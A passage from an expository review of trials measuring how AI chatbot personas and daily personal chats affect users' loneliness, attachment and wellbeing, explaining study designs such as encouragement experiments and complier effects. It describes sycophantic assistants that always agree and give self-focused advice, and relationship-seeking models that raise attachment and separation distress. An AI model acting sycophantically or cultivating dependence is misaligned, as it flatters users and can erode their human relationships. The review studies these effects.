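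The main comparison subtracts the average for the two negative doses from the average for the two positive ones. Relationship-seeking models increased attachment. To measure separation distress, participants rated their agreement each week, from 0 to 100, with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Ratings were 6.04 points higher with relationship-seeking models. Scores were also 10.34 points higher for feeling understood by the model and 5.83 points higher for inclination to seek AI companionship in future.

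Separation distress rose over the month at every dose, by an average of 1.92 points a week, mostly because of a jump in the final week, when daily access was about to end. Over the same period, the relationship-seeking models went from being 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding models to 4 points more engaging. A company that tested personas in a single session would overestimate how much people will enjoy the relationship-seeking one a month later.

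None of this showed up in wellbeing. The difference in emotional health mentioned in section one was 0.00 SD, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.05 to 0.05. Users of relationship-seeking models scored 0.04 SD better on social health, which combines loneliness and social connectedness, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. The narrow interval for emotional health makes an average effect as large as 0.10 SD, the benchmark that Fréget and colleagues cite, very unlikely over this period. The average could still hide serious harm to a very small number of people, and finding it would take a much larger sample.

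Participants' sadness at parting with the model may mean that losing it later lowered their wellbeing, but the trial couldn't measure this. They completed the last wellbeing questionnaires before the team told them that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Of those who had spent a month with the model, 44% chose to say goodbye, although it took extra time and they weren't paid for it. Another wellbeing survey two or three weeks later would have shown whether the people who had been sad to leave a friendly model were any worse off without it.

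#### The dose-response curve

With five doses, the team could estimate a curve as well as a single difference. They modeled most outcomes as a constant plus three terms:

b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

If only b₁ differs from zero, the outcome changes in a straight line with the dose; the other two terms let the line bend. For engagement and attachment, b₁ was positive and the other two coefficients were negative, so ratings rose with the dose, peaked at about 0.5 and were lower at 1. The team estimated that the median AI model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their model at a dose of 0.28. Typical assistants were therefore nearer to the peak than to the trial's most relationship-seeking version. An experiment with doses of only −1 and 1 would have missed the most relevant part of the curve.

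The curve can also show patterns that the main comparison misses. The main comparison subtracts the average for negative doses from the average for positive ones, which gives 1.5b₁ + 1.125b₃. The b₂ term cancels out because λ² is the same for opposite doses, such as 0.5 and −0.5. If very warm and very cold models were equally bad for people, the main comparison would therefore show no difference. Something similar happened with goodbyes. People said goodbye most often to moderately relationship-seeking models, but the rate was also raised at the coldest end, and the main comparison found no significant difference. At the coldest dose, 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt more negative toward the AI afterward, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses.

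#### Emotional topics and the single-session trial

The topic of conversation did affect wellbeing slightly. People assigned emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who debated policy (interval −0.11 to −0.01). Selection can't explain this difference, because the computer assigned the topics. But the comparison doesn't show whether the emotional conversations lowered emotional health or the policy debates raised it.

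Kirk and colleagues looked for an answer in a separate trial of 1,506 people, who had one session with the model and then no further contact for about a month. In that trial, neither dose nor topic affected wellbeing at the follow-up. Compared with this single-session group, people who had debated policy for a month in the other trial had better emotional health, by 0.09 SD. Those who had discussed emotional topics for a month were about the same as the single-session group, with a difference of 0.01 SD (interval −0.04 to 0.07). The team interprets this to mean that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more beneficial.

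This part of the evidence is much weaker because nobody randomly assigned people to one trial or the other. Both trials recruited from the same pool, but people who agree to a month of daily sessions may have more free time or steadier lives than people who agree to one session and a follow-up. Adjusting for their wellbeing at the start will not remove all such differences. The interval printed for the 0.09 figure, 0.08 to 0.25, is also so lopsided that at least one of the numbers is probably a misprint. Randomly assigning all 3,534 people to a single session or a full month would have avoided the selection problem.

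### Adjusting for how much people used the assistant

The analysis can also reintroduce selection into a trial. The best-known example is a four-week experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers divided 981 people among nine groups by crossing three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). Comparing the two voices comes closest to measuring the effect of the assistant's behavior, because the kind of conversation was mostly an instruction to the participant. The researchers asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and let them decide whether to use it more.

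The paper's conclusions changed between its first version in March 2025 and its revision in October, although both cover the same participants. According to the first abstract, voice chatbots initially appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but these advantages shrank at high levels of use. According to the revised abstract, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

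A claim about what voice does at high levels of use compares heavy users in one group with heavy users in another. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, but they decided how much to use their chatbot after trying it, so random assignment doesn't protect this comparison from bias. The same problem applies to Phang and colleagues' statement that voice was associated with better wellbeing "when controlling for usage duration".

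The invented population from section one shows what can go wrong. A computer assigns 5,000 people to a warm persona and 5,000 to a formal one, and each group contains 500 vulnerable people. This time, suppose neither the persona nor the amount of use affects loneliness. Vulnerable people score 60 for loneliness, and everyone else scores 40. With the formal persona, 250 vulnerable people and 500 others become heavy users. With the warm persona, which is more appealing, 400 vulnerable people and 1,600 others become heavy users.

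| Average loneliness | Warm persona | Formal persona | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as assigned | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0 |
| Heavy users | 44.0 | 46.7 | −2.7 |
| Light users | 40.7 | 41.2 | −0.5 |

The warm persona has no effect, but it looks beneficial among both heavy and light users. The formal persona attracts heavy use mainly from people with a strong need to talk, so a third of its heavy users are vulnerable. The warm persona also attracts heavy use from people who simply enjoy it, which lowers the vulnerable share to a fifth. Among light users, the vulnerable share is 3% with the warm persona and 6% with the formal one, so the warm persona looks better there too. A regression that adjusts for heavy use would combine the two comparisons and estimate that the warm persona lowers loneliness by about 1 point, or 0.17 SD. Heavy users also look lonelier than light users under both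 personas, which matches the second finding in the revised abstract, even though use has no effect here.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's loneliness at the start. In the invented example, that would solve the problem, because the starting score identifies the vulnerable people. It would not help with a participant whose partner leaves in the second week, as with the bereaved users in section two. Analyzing the change in her score instead would not help either. OpenAI acknowledged in its account of the trial that the links between extended use and worse outcomes were correlational, not causal.

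The safe analysis compares the groups as assigned and treats the amount of use as another outcome. In that analysis, the revised paper's main result is that the conditions did not differ significantly. This is weaker evidence of no effect than the results of Kirk and colleagues. With about 327 people using each version of ChatGPT, the margin of error on a difference between two versions would be around 0.15 SD, or perhaps half that after adjusting for starting scores.

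### Sycophancy and other people

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether an assistant that always agrees changes how people feel about the humans in their lives. Their three-week trial assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI. Participants with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, each at least seven turns long. The team chose dilemmas in which the user is considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement would matter most there. The effects would probably be smaller in everyday use, where much of the conversation is about harmless things.

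People with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their social interactions than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale (a difference of 0.20 SD). They also became more inclined to take personal problems to the assistant. Both groups still preferred to ask friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and felt about as well understood by them. As in the other trials, the persona had no detectable effect on how good or bad people felt in general.

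The result for social satisfaction deserves some caution. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure, and three of their four main outcomes showed no significant effect. The 0.19-point gap could also mean either that the sycophantic assistant lowered satisfaction or that the neutral one raised it. Ratings from the group with no AI would help distinguish these, but that group took only the first and last surveys, and the team describes social satisfaction as part of the surveys people took during the three weeks.

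The team's explanation is less secure than the effect itself. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points. After the researchers adjusted for the gap, the remaining effect on social satisfaction was no longer significant. They concluded that satisfaction fell because the AI made people feel almost as understood as the humans in their lives did. But the gap developed after the assignment, like the amount of use in the trial by Fang and colleagues. If a participant falls out with a friend, for example, she will feel less understood by people and less satisfied with her social life, and the adjustment will attribute some of her dissatisfaction to the AI.

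Another possibility is that the sycophantic assistant lowered satisfaction by giving different advice. The researchers found that its suggestions were more self-focused and less considerate of others, and someone who acts on such advice may have worse conversations with friends. In the researchers' separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more. This is evidence against a related explanation, that people come away thinking worse of their friends, but it doesn't test the effect of acting on bad advice, because participants had no time to do so.

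Dropout makes comparisons with the group that had no AI less reliable than the comparison between sycophantic and neutral assistants. About 16% of people with an assistant did not complete all 12 sessions, while 10% of the group with no AI missed one of their two surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout, but their test statistic (2.05, p = 0.36) fits a test of three groups, presumably the three with an assistant. If the four groups were equal in size, a gap this large between people with and without an assistant would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

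### After a single conversation

Single-session experiments have found larger and more favorable effects. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues randomly assigned 1,381 people to talk for 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4. One was a caring companion named Jessie, another was a helpful assistant that offered no emotional responses, and the third could only convert units, do basic arithmetic and correct grammar. Participants rated their loneliness just before and just after the chat. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, the limited chatbot had no effect, the helpful one reduced loneliness a little, and the companion reduced it most.

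These chatbots differed in more than tone. The two unemotional ones were named "AI assistant", labeled each message as AI-generated, and displayed a processing notice where the companion displayed "Jessie is writing". Part of the companion's advantage could come from these labels. A smaller experiment by the same team suggests that labels might matter. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points out of 100 after a chat with an AI companion and by 9.9 points when the team presented the chatbot as a human. This result is inconclusive because the groups had only 54 and 32 people, and the second group started out lonelier.

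The same experiment shows how much the answer depends on the alternative:

| What people did for the session | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talked to a person | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watched YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Did nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The companion lowered loneliness by almost 12 points compared with doing nothing and by less than 4 compared with watching YouTube. It made practically no difference compared with talking to a person. These are use effects, since the participants differed in whether they talked to a chatbot.

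De Freitas and colleagues also had people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, and compared them with people who only reported their loneliness. Each chat lowered loneliness by about 6 points. If that relief had lasted until the next day and built up, the companion group's loneliness should have fallen faster over the week than the other group's. It fell by 0.9 points a day, compared with 1.4 in the group without a chatbot. The benefit seems to have been real but brief, which is easier to reconcile with the monthly results of Kirk and colleagues. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) is consistent with this. In that experiment, 183 people spent 10 minutes a day for three weeks on either a companion chatbot or word games, and the chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health.

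A single session can also produce early signs of harm. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people each have one conversation with an assistant about a personal problem. Those with the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to feel understood by a friend, partner or relative (0.18 SD) and were more likely to feel they had already talked the problem through enough (0.26 SD). These are expectations about a conversation that had not yet happened, and the three-week trial found no drop in the time people spent with others.

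### What a fixed schedule leaves out

In most of these trials, the researchers decided how much people would use the assistant. That makes the groups easy to compare, but it removes one of the main ways in which a persona could affect people's lives. Outside a trial, the effect of changing a persona is roughly:

effect with use unchanged + (extra hours the persona causes × effect of each extra hour)

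Suppose a warm persona has no effect at a fixed amount of use but leads people to spend three more hours a week with the assistant, and each extra weekly hour adds half a point of loneliness because it replaces time with friends. The persona then raises loneliness by 1.5 points in total, but a trial with a fixed schedule would measure no effect. The trials give some reason to expect extra use. Relationship-seeking models made people more interested in AI companionship, and when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their assistants, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people were free to use the chatbot more than required, but they averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, perhaps because paid participants do what the study asks and then stop.

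The total exposure was also small, at 100 to 200 minutes over twenty sessions of 5 to 10 minutes each. A person who talks to a companion for an hour a day reaches that within four days. Friendships may take many months to weaken or recover, and Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects they found would grow or level off. A longer trial would cost more and lose more participants, though a company could run one inside its own product without paying people to take part.

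The models are a further limitation. Kirk and colleagues needed one whose internals they could modify, because outside researchers can't add a steering vector to a closed commercial model without its developer's help. They used Llama 3.1, which they describe as several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading systems of 2025. Ibrahim and colleagues used written instructions, which outside researchers can give to a closed model, but they ran their experiments in early 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 and wiped its memory between conversations. It isn't obvious which way these limitations bias the results. A more capable assistant might give better advice and improve people's wellbeing, or it might be a more convincing substitute for a friend.

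## Experiments that encourage people to use an assistant or change its settings

Researchers can rarely control how much people use an assistant in ordinary life or which persona they choose. In an encouragement design, they instead give a randomly chosen group a prompt or incentive to do something, and each person decides whether to do it. The encouragement could be a request to talk to a chatbot every evening, a free subscription, or a message about a personality setting. People can keep their own assistants and use them for as long as they like, so the design avoids the fixed schedules of most trials in section three. But many people ignore the encouragement, and others would have done the same thing without it.

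A health service deciding whether to advise people to talk to a chatbot needs the intention-to-treat effect, the difference in outcomes between the groups as assigned, whether or not people followed the suggestion. This usually understates the chats' effect on the people who have them, because the average includes people whose behavior never changed. Comparing people who followed the suggestion with people who didn't would reintroduce selection bias, since lonely people may be more willing to follow it.

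### The complier effect

Suppose researchers encourage half of a large sample to have a personal conversation with an AI every day. A month later, 50% of the encouraged people and 10% of the others are doing so, and the encouraged group is 0.04 SD lonelier than the other group.

If the encouragement didn't stop anyone from chatting daily, the sample contains three kinds of people. Always-takers (10%) chat daily with or without encouragement, never-takers (50%) don't chat daily even if encouraged, and compliers (40%) chat daily only if encouraged. Researchers can't identify individual compliers, because an encouraged person who chats daily could also be an always-taker. But random assignment puts about the same share of each kind in both groups.

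The encouragement does not change whether always-takers and never-takers chat. If it affects loneliness only through the chats, it has no effect on these people's loneliness, and the whole difference between the groups comes from the compliers:

intention-to-treat effect = share of compliers × average effect among compliers

The share of compliers equals the first stage, which is how much the encouragement changed the exposure it was meant to change. Here it is 50% − 10%, or 40 percentage points. Rearranging gives the complier effect, also called the local average treatment effect:

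complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / first stage = 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10 SD

The division enlarges the estimate and its margin of error by the same factor, so it makes the result no more certain. With 8,000 people, the margin is about 0.04 SD for the intention-to-treat effect and about 0.11 SD for the complier effect. The result in the example would just miss statistical significance on either measure.

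#### What the formula assumes

The encouragement must be assigned at random, or the two groups may differ from the start. It must also affect the outcome only through the exposure being studied, an assumption called the exclusion restriction. Reminders could easily violate this assumption. For example, a woman who is asked every evening whether she has talked about her feelings may notice how empty the evening is and feel lonelier without ever opening the chatbot.

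If the reminders alone add 0.02 SD to the encouraged group's loneliness, only the other 0.02 SD comes from the chats. The true complier effect is then 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05 SD, half of what the formula gives. In general, the bias is the direct effect of the encouragement divided by the first stage, and a bigger sample does not reduce it. If the encouragement had raised daily chatting by only 5 percentage points, the same reminders would have biased the estimate by 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.40 SD, far larger than the wellbeing effects in the month-long trials.

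A weak first stage also makes the estimate imprecise. With 8,000 people and a first stage of 5 points, the margin of error on the complier effect would be almost 0.9 SD, so the study would be nearly useless even if the reminders did no harm.

The formula also assumes that the encouragement causes nobody to do the opposite of what it asks. Suppose 45% of people start chatting daily because of the request, while 5% would have chatted daily but stop because they find the request intrusive. The first stage is still 40 points. If daily chats add 0.10 SD of loneliness for the people who start, and would have added 0.50 SD for those who stop, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.45 × 0.10 − 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.02 SD. The formula would divide this by 0.40 and give 0.05 SD, half the effect on the people who started.

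Real encouragement also changes behavior by degrees. If researchers count only daily users as exposed, a person who goes from using the assistant on no days to twelve days a month still counts as unexposed. The formula then adds any effect on this person to the effect on the compliers and exaggerates it. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the encouragement's effect by the change in the average number of days of use. If the encouragement raised that average from 4 to 16 days a month and loneliness by 0.04 SD, each extra day would add about 0.003 SD. Use on all 28 days of a month would add about 0.09 SD, but only if the last day has as much effect as the first.

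### A month of personal conversations in France

The French experiment whose plan appeared in section one used this design and had adverse results. The trial's public registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), lists 26 January to 28 February 2026 as the planned intervention dates. The researchers planned to recruit 10,000 adults from a commercial online panel and expected 20% to drop out. A pilot with 1,000 people had found no difference in dropout between the groups. The full experiment covered 12,365 people, according to the *Fortune* article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

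The survey platform randomly chose half the participants to talk to a chatbot every day for 28 days. The instructions in the study's *Questionnaire* suggested topics such as their day, feelings, goals and worries, and let them decide how long to talk. People who had never used a chatbot could watch a short video explaining how. The control group carried on as usual. Both groups kept a private daily record of whether they had talked to an AI about personal matters, and both could earn a bonus for finishing the study and reporting the total number of days they had done so.

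The main analysis in the plan is an intention-to-treat comparison that adjusts for where people started:

later score = α + β × assigned to chat + γ × earlier score + θ × other characteristics + unexplained variation

Here β is the effect of being asked. Random assignment already removes selection. Adjusting for earlier scores and characteristics such as age and household size makes the estimate of β more precise by reducing unexplained variation. Fréget and colleagues did not plan to estimate a complier effect, though they called the number of days of personal conversation their key first-stage measure.

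*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the working paper with the results, reports that the request substantially increased people's use of AI for emotional and social purposes. The people asked to chat ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the control group, and they ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time in person with friends and family.

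This is the best evidence so far that daily personal conversations with ordinary assistants can leave people worse off. The direction is clear, but an experiment with about 12,000 people can detect very small effects. It has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.05 SD, half the benchmark in section one. The agreement between the outcomes also adds less support than it might seem to, because people who feel lonelier usually report lower life satisfaction too.

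The people asked to chat also rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the control group rated theirs. As with the heavy users in section three, random assignment does not rule out selection bias in this comparison, because only people who had personal conversations could rate them, and the raters in the control group had chosen to have theirs.

Estimating a complier effect from this trial would require an accurate first stage, but the number of days is self-reported. People who agreed to chat every day may be reluctant to admit how often they forgot. If reported daily chatting rose by 40 points but the true rise was 25, an intention-to-treat effect of 0.04 SD would imply a complier effect of 0.16 SD, not 0.10. Keeping a record could also have changed the control group's behavior. Both groups saw the same sample record, in which an imaginary participant had talked to an AI about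 personal matters on 27 of 28 days, and some people in the control group may have taken that as a hint to do the same.

#### Whether the request itself could cause loneliness

Fréget and colleagues write that the increase in AI use led to the worse outcomes. This claim goes further than the intention-to-treat effect and depends on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the encouragement affected outcomes only through AI use. But they had asked people to talk about their feelings and worries every day for a month, which might affect mood even without an AI.

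Whether this violates the restriction depends on how we define the exposure. If the exposure is a daily personal conversation with an AI, any reflection during the conversation is part of it and causes no problem. If the exposure is AI use in general, the restriction fails because the request changed what people discussed with the AI as well as how much they used it. Someone who went over her worries with a chatbot each evening might have felt equally lonely after writing them in a notebook.

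Reflection outside the conversations is a problem under either definition. While filling in her record, a participant may think about the day's disappointments and then write "no". The control group's record should cancel part of this effect, since its members also had to think each day about whether they had discussed personal matters with an AI. But a "no" in the other group meant failing at a task the person had agreed to do, whereas the control group only recorded what had happened.

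The trials in section three give some evidence that the topic matters. Kirk and colleagues found slightly worse emotional health after a month of emotional topics than after a month of policy debates. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of personal topics, but their trial could easily have missed a difference that small.

The increase in dinners eaten alone is harder to explain by reflection. Thinking about her social life could make a person describe herself as lonelier, but it should not directly change how often she eats dinner alone. It could do so indirectly if going over her worries left her too low to call a friend. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations may prolong brooding and leave people slightly less inclined to go out, though brooding without an AI could have the same effect.

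Researchers can partly test the restriction by looking at people whose AI use the request did not change. The first survey asked people who hadn't used AI in the past three months why not, and one possible answer was that they didn't want to. If the request barely changed AI use among people who gave that answer but still made them lonelier, something other than the conversations must have caused it. The test has limited power, though. If a tenth of the sample gave that answer, the margin of error would be about 0.11 SD, too wide to detect a direct effect of 0.02 SD.

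Fréget and colleagues could have learned more by asking a third group to write privately about the same topics every day. Comparing this group with the control group would show the combined effect of being asked to reflect and doing so, and comparing it with the group that chatted with the AI would show what the AI added.

### How the comparison and the product change the answer

Four smaller trials assigned people to use a chatbot or gave them access to one. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot named Sam with a human texting partner in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano tested the companion app Replika in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) assigned people to one of four commercial assistants in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional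 Use of AI Conversational Agent*. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, a wellbeing app with a chatbot, in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*.

| Product | People | Requested use | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 296 first-semester students | Daily for 2 weeks | Texting another student, or a one-sentence journal | Loneliness fell only among students who texted a person |
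| Replika | 183 US adults | 10 minutes a day for 3 weeks | Word games | No significant overall effect on loneliness or social health |
| ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi | 149 adults | 10 minutes a day for 5 weeks | Usual use of AI and the internet | Attachment to the AI rose |
| Flourish | 486 US students | Twice a week for 6 weeks | Waiting list | Mood improved, and loneliness fell slightly faster |

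#### What the other group did

Comparing chatbot users with people who carry on as usual measures the effect of everything that changes when someone takes up a chatbot, including the daily routine, the attention from researchers and whatever the person gave up to make time. Comparing them with people given another daily task removes the effects of whatever the two tasks share. Li and colleagues' journaling group is close to the comparison group that the French experiment lacked, because journaling also required a little writing every day. According to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, a summary from the University of British Columbia, students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. However, two weeks of chatting reduced their loneliness no more than two weeks of journaling.

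The comparison with a human partner is harder to interpret because the students in each pair met in person before they started texting, according to Lila Metko's summary of the study for the newsletter BrainPost. Part of the benefit may come from that meeting, or from the prospect of seeing their partner again on campus. The result supports introducing new students to one another, but it is weaker evidence that messages from a human reduce loneliness more than the same messages from a machine. A fairer test would have paired students who never met.

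Word games, a different kind of baseline, take the same ten minutes and also involve text, but they require no personal reflection. So if Replika had made people lonelier than the games did, either the chatbot or the personal topics could have been the cause.

Neither trial can rule out an effect like the one in France. With about 99 students in each of Li and colleagues' groups, the margin of error on a difference in loneliness would be about 0.28 SD, or somewhat less after adjusting for starting scores. Guingrich and Graziano's margin would be about the same. A harm of 0.05 or 0.10 SD would usually go undetected in either trial.

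Guingrich and Graziano also looked for an effect within the Replika group. People who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and people who saw it that way said it had affected their relationships more. But the researchers did not assign how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so people who saw it as humanlike may have differed in other ways. They also measured impact as the distance from a neutral answer, which gives "very helpful" and "very harmful" the same score. The finding may help researchers decide whom to study next, but it doesn't show that seeing a chatbot as humanlike is harmful.

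#### Asking the two groups different questions

Like the French team, Chandra and colleagues compared using an assistant with usual life. Their participants talked to the assigned assistant about emotional subjects such as stress at work, and some tried to build a friendship with it. Among these participants, reported attachment to the AI rose by 33 percentage points and perceptions of its empathy by 26.

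However, people with an assigned assistant rated that assistant, while the comparison group rated AI agents in general. Part of the difference in growth could arise because people have plenty of room to become attached to an unfamiliar assistant but may already have settled views about AI as a whole. Chandra and colleagues measured loneliness in the screening survey but not in the weekly surveys, so their weekly data can show growing attachment but not whether people became more or less lonely. About a quarter of the participants dropped out.

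The study assigned each person to one of four AI assistants and gave everyone the same instructions, so differences in wellbeing between the groups could in principle show an effect of the assistant's behavior. But only 21 to 23 people per assistant finished the study, so the margin of error on a difference between two assistants would be about 0.6 standard deviations. The assistants also differed in too many ways to tell which behavior mattered.

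#### What the product encouraged people to do

The Flourish trial may have found benefits because of the product itself. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks about the user's mood, talks briefly, and then recommends an activity, such as walking in nature, writing a journal entry or paying someone a compliment. Most of the French participants used ordinary assistants and were asked to talk about themselves. A chatbot that encourages people to see their friends could reduce loneliness even if talking to chatbots does not.

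After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive mood than students on the waiting list, by 0.33 SD. Both groups became less lonely over the semester, but the app group improved slightly faster. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Students used it on 3.5 days a week on average, for a total of roughly 5 to 20 minutes, which is far less than in most of the other trials.

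Using a waiting list as the comparison makes it hard to separate the app's effects from the effects of presenting it as a wellbeing app. Students know the app is supposed to help, and some may report improvement because they expect it. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It matters more here than in France, where the researchers described their study as a survey about AI use and promised no benefit. Giving a comparison group the same activities through an app without a chatbot would have helped address this, and would also show whether the benefits came from the conversations or from the compliments and walks.

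The statistical evidence is also modest. The main tests checked whether the two groups diverged over time, and the significant results had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. A strict correction for testing a dozen outcomes would require p-values below about 0.004, though that threshold is too strict for outcomes that tend to rise and fall together. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third, De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. The researchers who ran recruitment and data collection declared no conflicts of interest.

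Students on the waiting list had no access to the app, so this trial had no always-takers. The complier effect depends on how many students with access used the app. The reported standard deviation of weekly use is 3.46 days, almost the largest possible for a number between 0 and 7. Unless that is a misprint, about half the students used it every day and the other half hardly ever did, so the complier effect would be about twice the intention-to-treat effect.

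### Prompting people to change a persona

All these trials mainly test the effects of using an assistant. An AI company could test the effects of an assistant's behavior in the same way, by randomly prompting some existing users to open a personality setting. The prompt would lead some of them to change how the assistant talks to them. Because they would choose the change and could reverse it, they should feel less loss than after a forced replacement.

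A prompt that recommends one persona and offers a button that switches to it is better than a neutral message such as "Choose how your assistant talks to you". After a neutral message, some people would switch from formal to warm, and others from warm to formal. If 6% of users moved in each direction, 12% would have a new persona but the share with the warm one would not change, so the first stage would be zero.

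That prompt could still violate the exclusion restriction. It might lead people to use the assistant more, or remind them that its warmth is a setting. The company could reduce the problem by randomly assigning one group to get a message recommending the warm persona and another to get an equally friendly message recommending the formal one. Comparing the groups cancels out any effect the two messages have in common. The first stage is then the share of the first group using the warm persona minus the share of the second group using it.

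Most people ignore such messages, so the experiment has to be very large. Assigning personas directly would take about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD. Under an encouragement design, the required number is:

3,100 / (first stage)²

With a first stage of 9.4 points, the experiment needs about 350,000 people to answer a wellbeing questionnaire. If one user in twenty responds, the company has to include about 7 million users. A large company could do that, but outside researchers would need the company's help. A stronger prompt, such as a free month of a paid plan for trying the persona, would require fewer people, but the free month might affect wellbeing or use in other ways.

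### Who the compliers are

Even a well-run experiment of this kind may miss the people the company worries about most. In section one's invented company, half of the 1,000 vulnerable users and a tenth of the 9,000 others chose the warm persona on their own. If a prompt raises these shares to 54% and 20%, the compliers are 40 vulnerable users and 900 others.

If warmth helps only the vulnerable users, by 6 points each, the compliers' average effect is much smaller than the two averages already worked out in section one:

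| Group | Vulnerable share | Average effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 10% | −0.6 |
| Users who chose warmth without a prompt | 36% | −2.1 |
| Compliers | 4% | −0.3 |

The company would wrongly conclude that warmth barely matters, because most of the vulnerable users who wanted it already had it. The mistake would be just as large if warmth harmed them. The estimate is correct, but only for the people who respond to prompts.

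Real data suggest this could happen. CRÉDOC, a French institute that surveys living conditions, found that 40% of people who use AI for emotional or social purposes said they were always or often lonely, compared with 18% of the rest of the population. Such people may already be having daily personal conversations when researchers ask them to start. In the French experiment they would be always-takers, and the difference between the groups would not measure how those conversations had affected them.

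Researchers can estimate what share of the compliers are vulnerable, even though they cannot identify individual compliers. If they measure loneliness before sending the prompts, they can calculate the first stage separately for vulnerable users and for everyone else. In the example, it is 4 points for vulnerable users and 10 for the others. Since vulnerable people make up a tenth of users, their share of the compliers is 0.1 × 4 / 9.4, or about 4%. Researchers could publish this figure beside the complier effect to warn readers not to apply the result to vulnerable users. The French team planned a related check, comparing the effect of the request on people who started out more and less lonely. That comparison would still not measure how daily use affects the lonely people who had already taken it up.

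Recruiting only lonely people who have not yet started using an assistant would test more directly how starting affects them. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of severely lonely college students in China. Those who used Replika had larger falls in loneliness after one, three and five months than those who relied on standard psychological support. Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect of the same product on a general sample of adults. Severely lonely students may benefit more, but the studies also differed in length, country and comparison group, which could also explain the different results.

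To study people who already rely on a warm persona, the company would have to recommend the formal one. Some vulnerable users would then be compliers, but they would also be giving up a way of relating to the assistant that they had chosen, so the result would include the effect of that loss. Similarly, to study people who already use an assistant every day, researchers have to encourage them to stop, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues did with active ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026).

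## Experiments that pay users to stop

In an abstention experiment, researchers pay a randomly chosen group to give up an assistant for a while and compare them with people who can keep using it. This changes the behavior of established users, including people who would have been always-takers in the French experiment because they already talked to an AI every day. Trials of new users miss these people, and also miss any effect that takes a year to develop, such as losing the habit of asking colleagues for help. Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, said in an interview that her team ran its experiment partly because many researchers had tested what happens when people start using AI, and the team wanted to know what sustained use does (Dolan, 2026, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*). People who have never used an assistant are also becoming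 harder to recruit.

### Stopping is not the reverse of starting

Experiments that pay users to stop measure the use effect mixed with the short-term effect of going without something familiar. For the invented user in section one, the warm assistant had a use effect of −3 points of loneliness and a loss effect of +7. If researchers paid her to stop and she reacted as she did to the loss, they would conclude that the assistant had made her 7 points less lonely, although 4 of those points came from missing it. A paid break would probably hurt less than a permanent loss, because she would have agreed to it and would know when it would end.

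Short experiments can also make abstention look better than it is. Suppose a man who always asks ChatGPT for recipes stops using it. In the first week he phones his mother for recipes instead, but by the third month he has bought a cookbook and no longer calls. A two-week experiment would count the calls as a benefit of living without AI and miss that they stopped. A break of several months, with regular surveys, would show which effects fade.

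### Two weeks without ChatGPT

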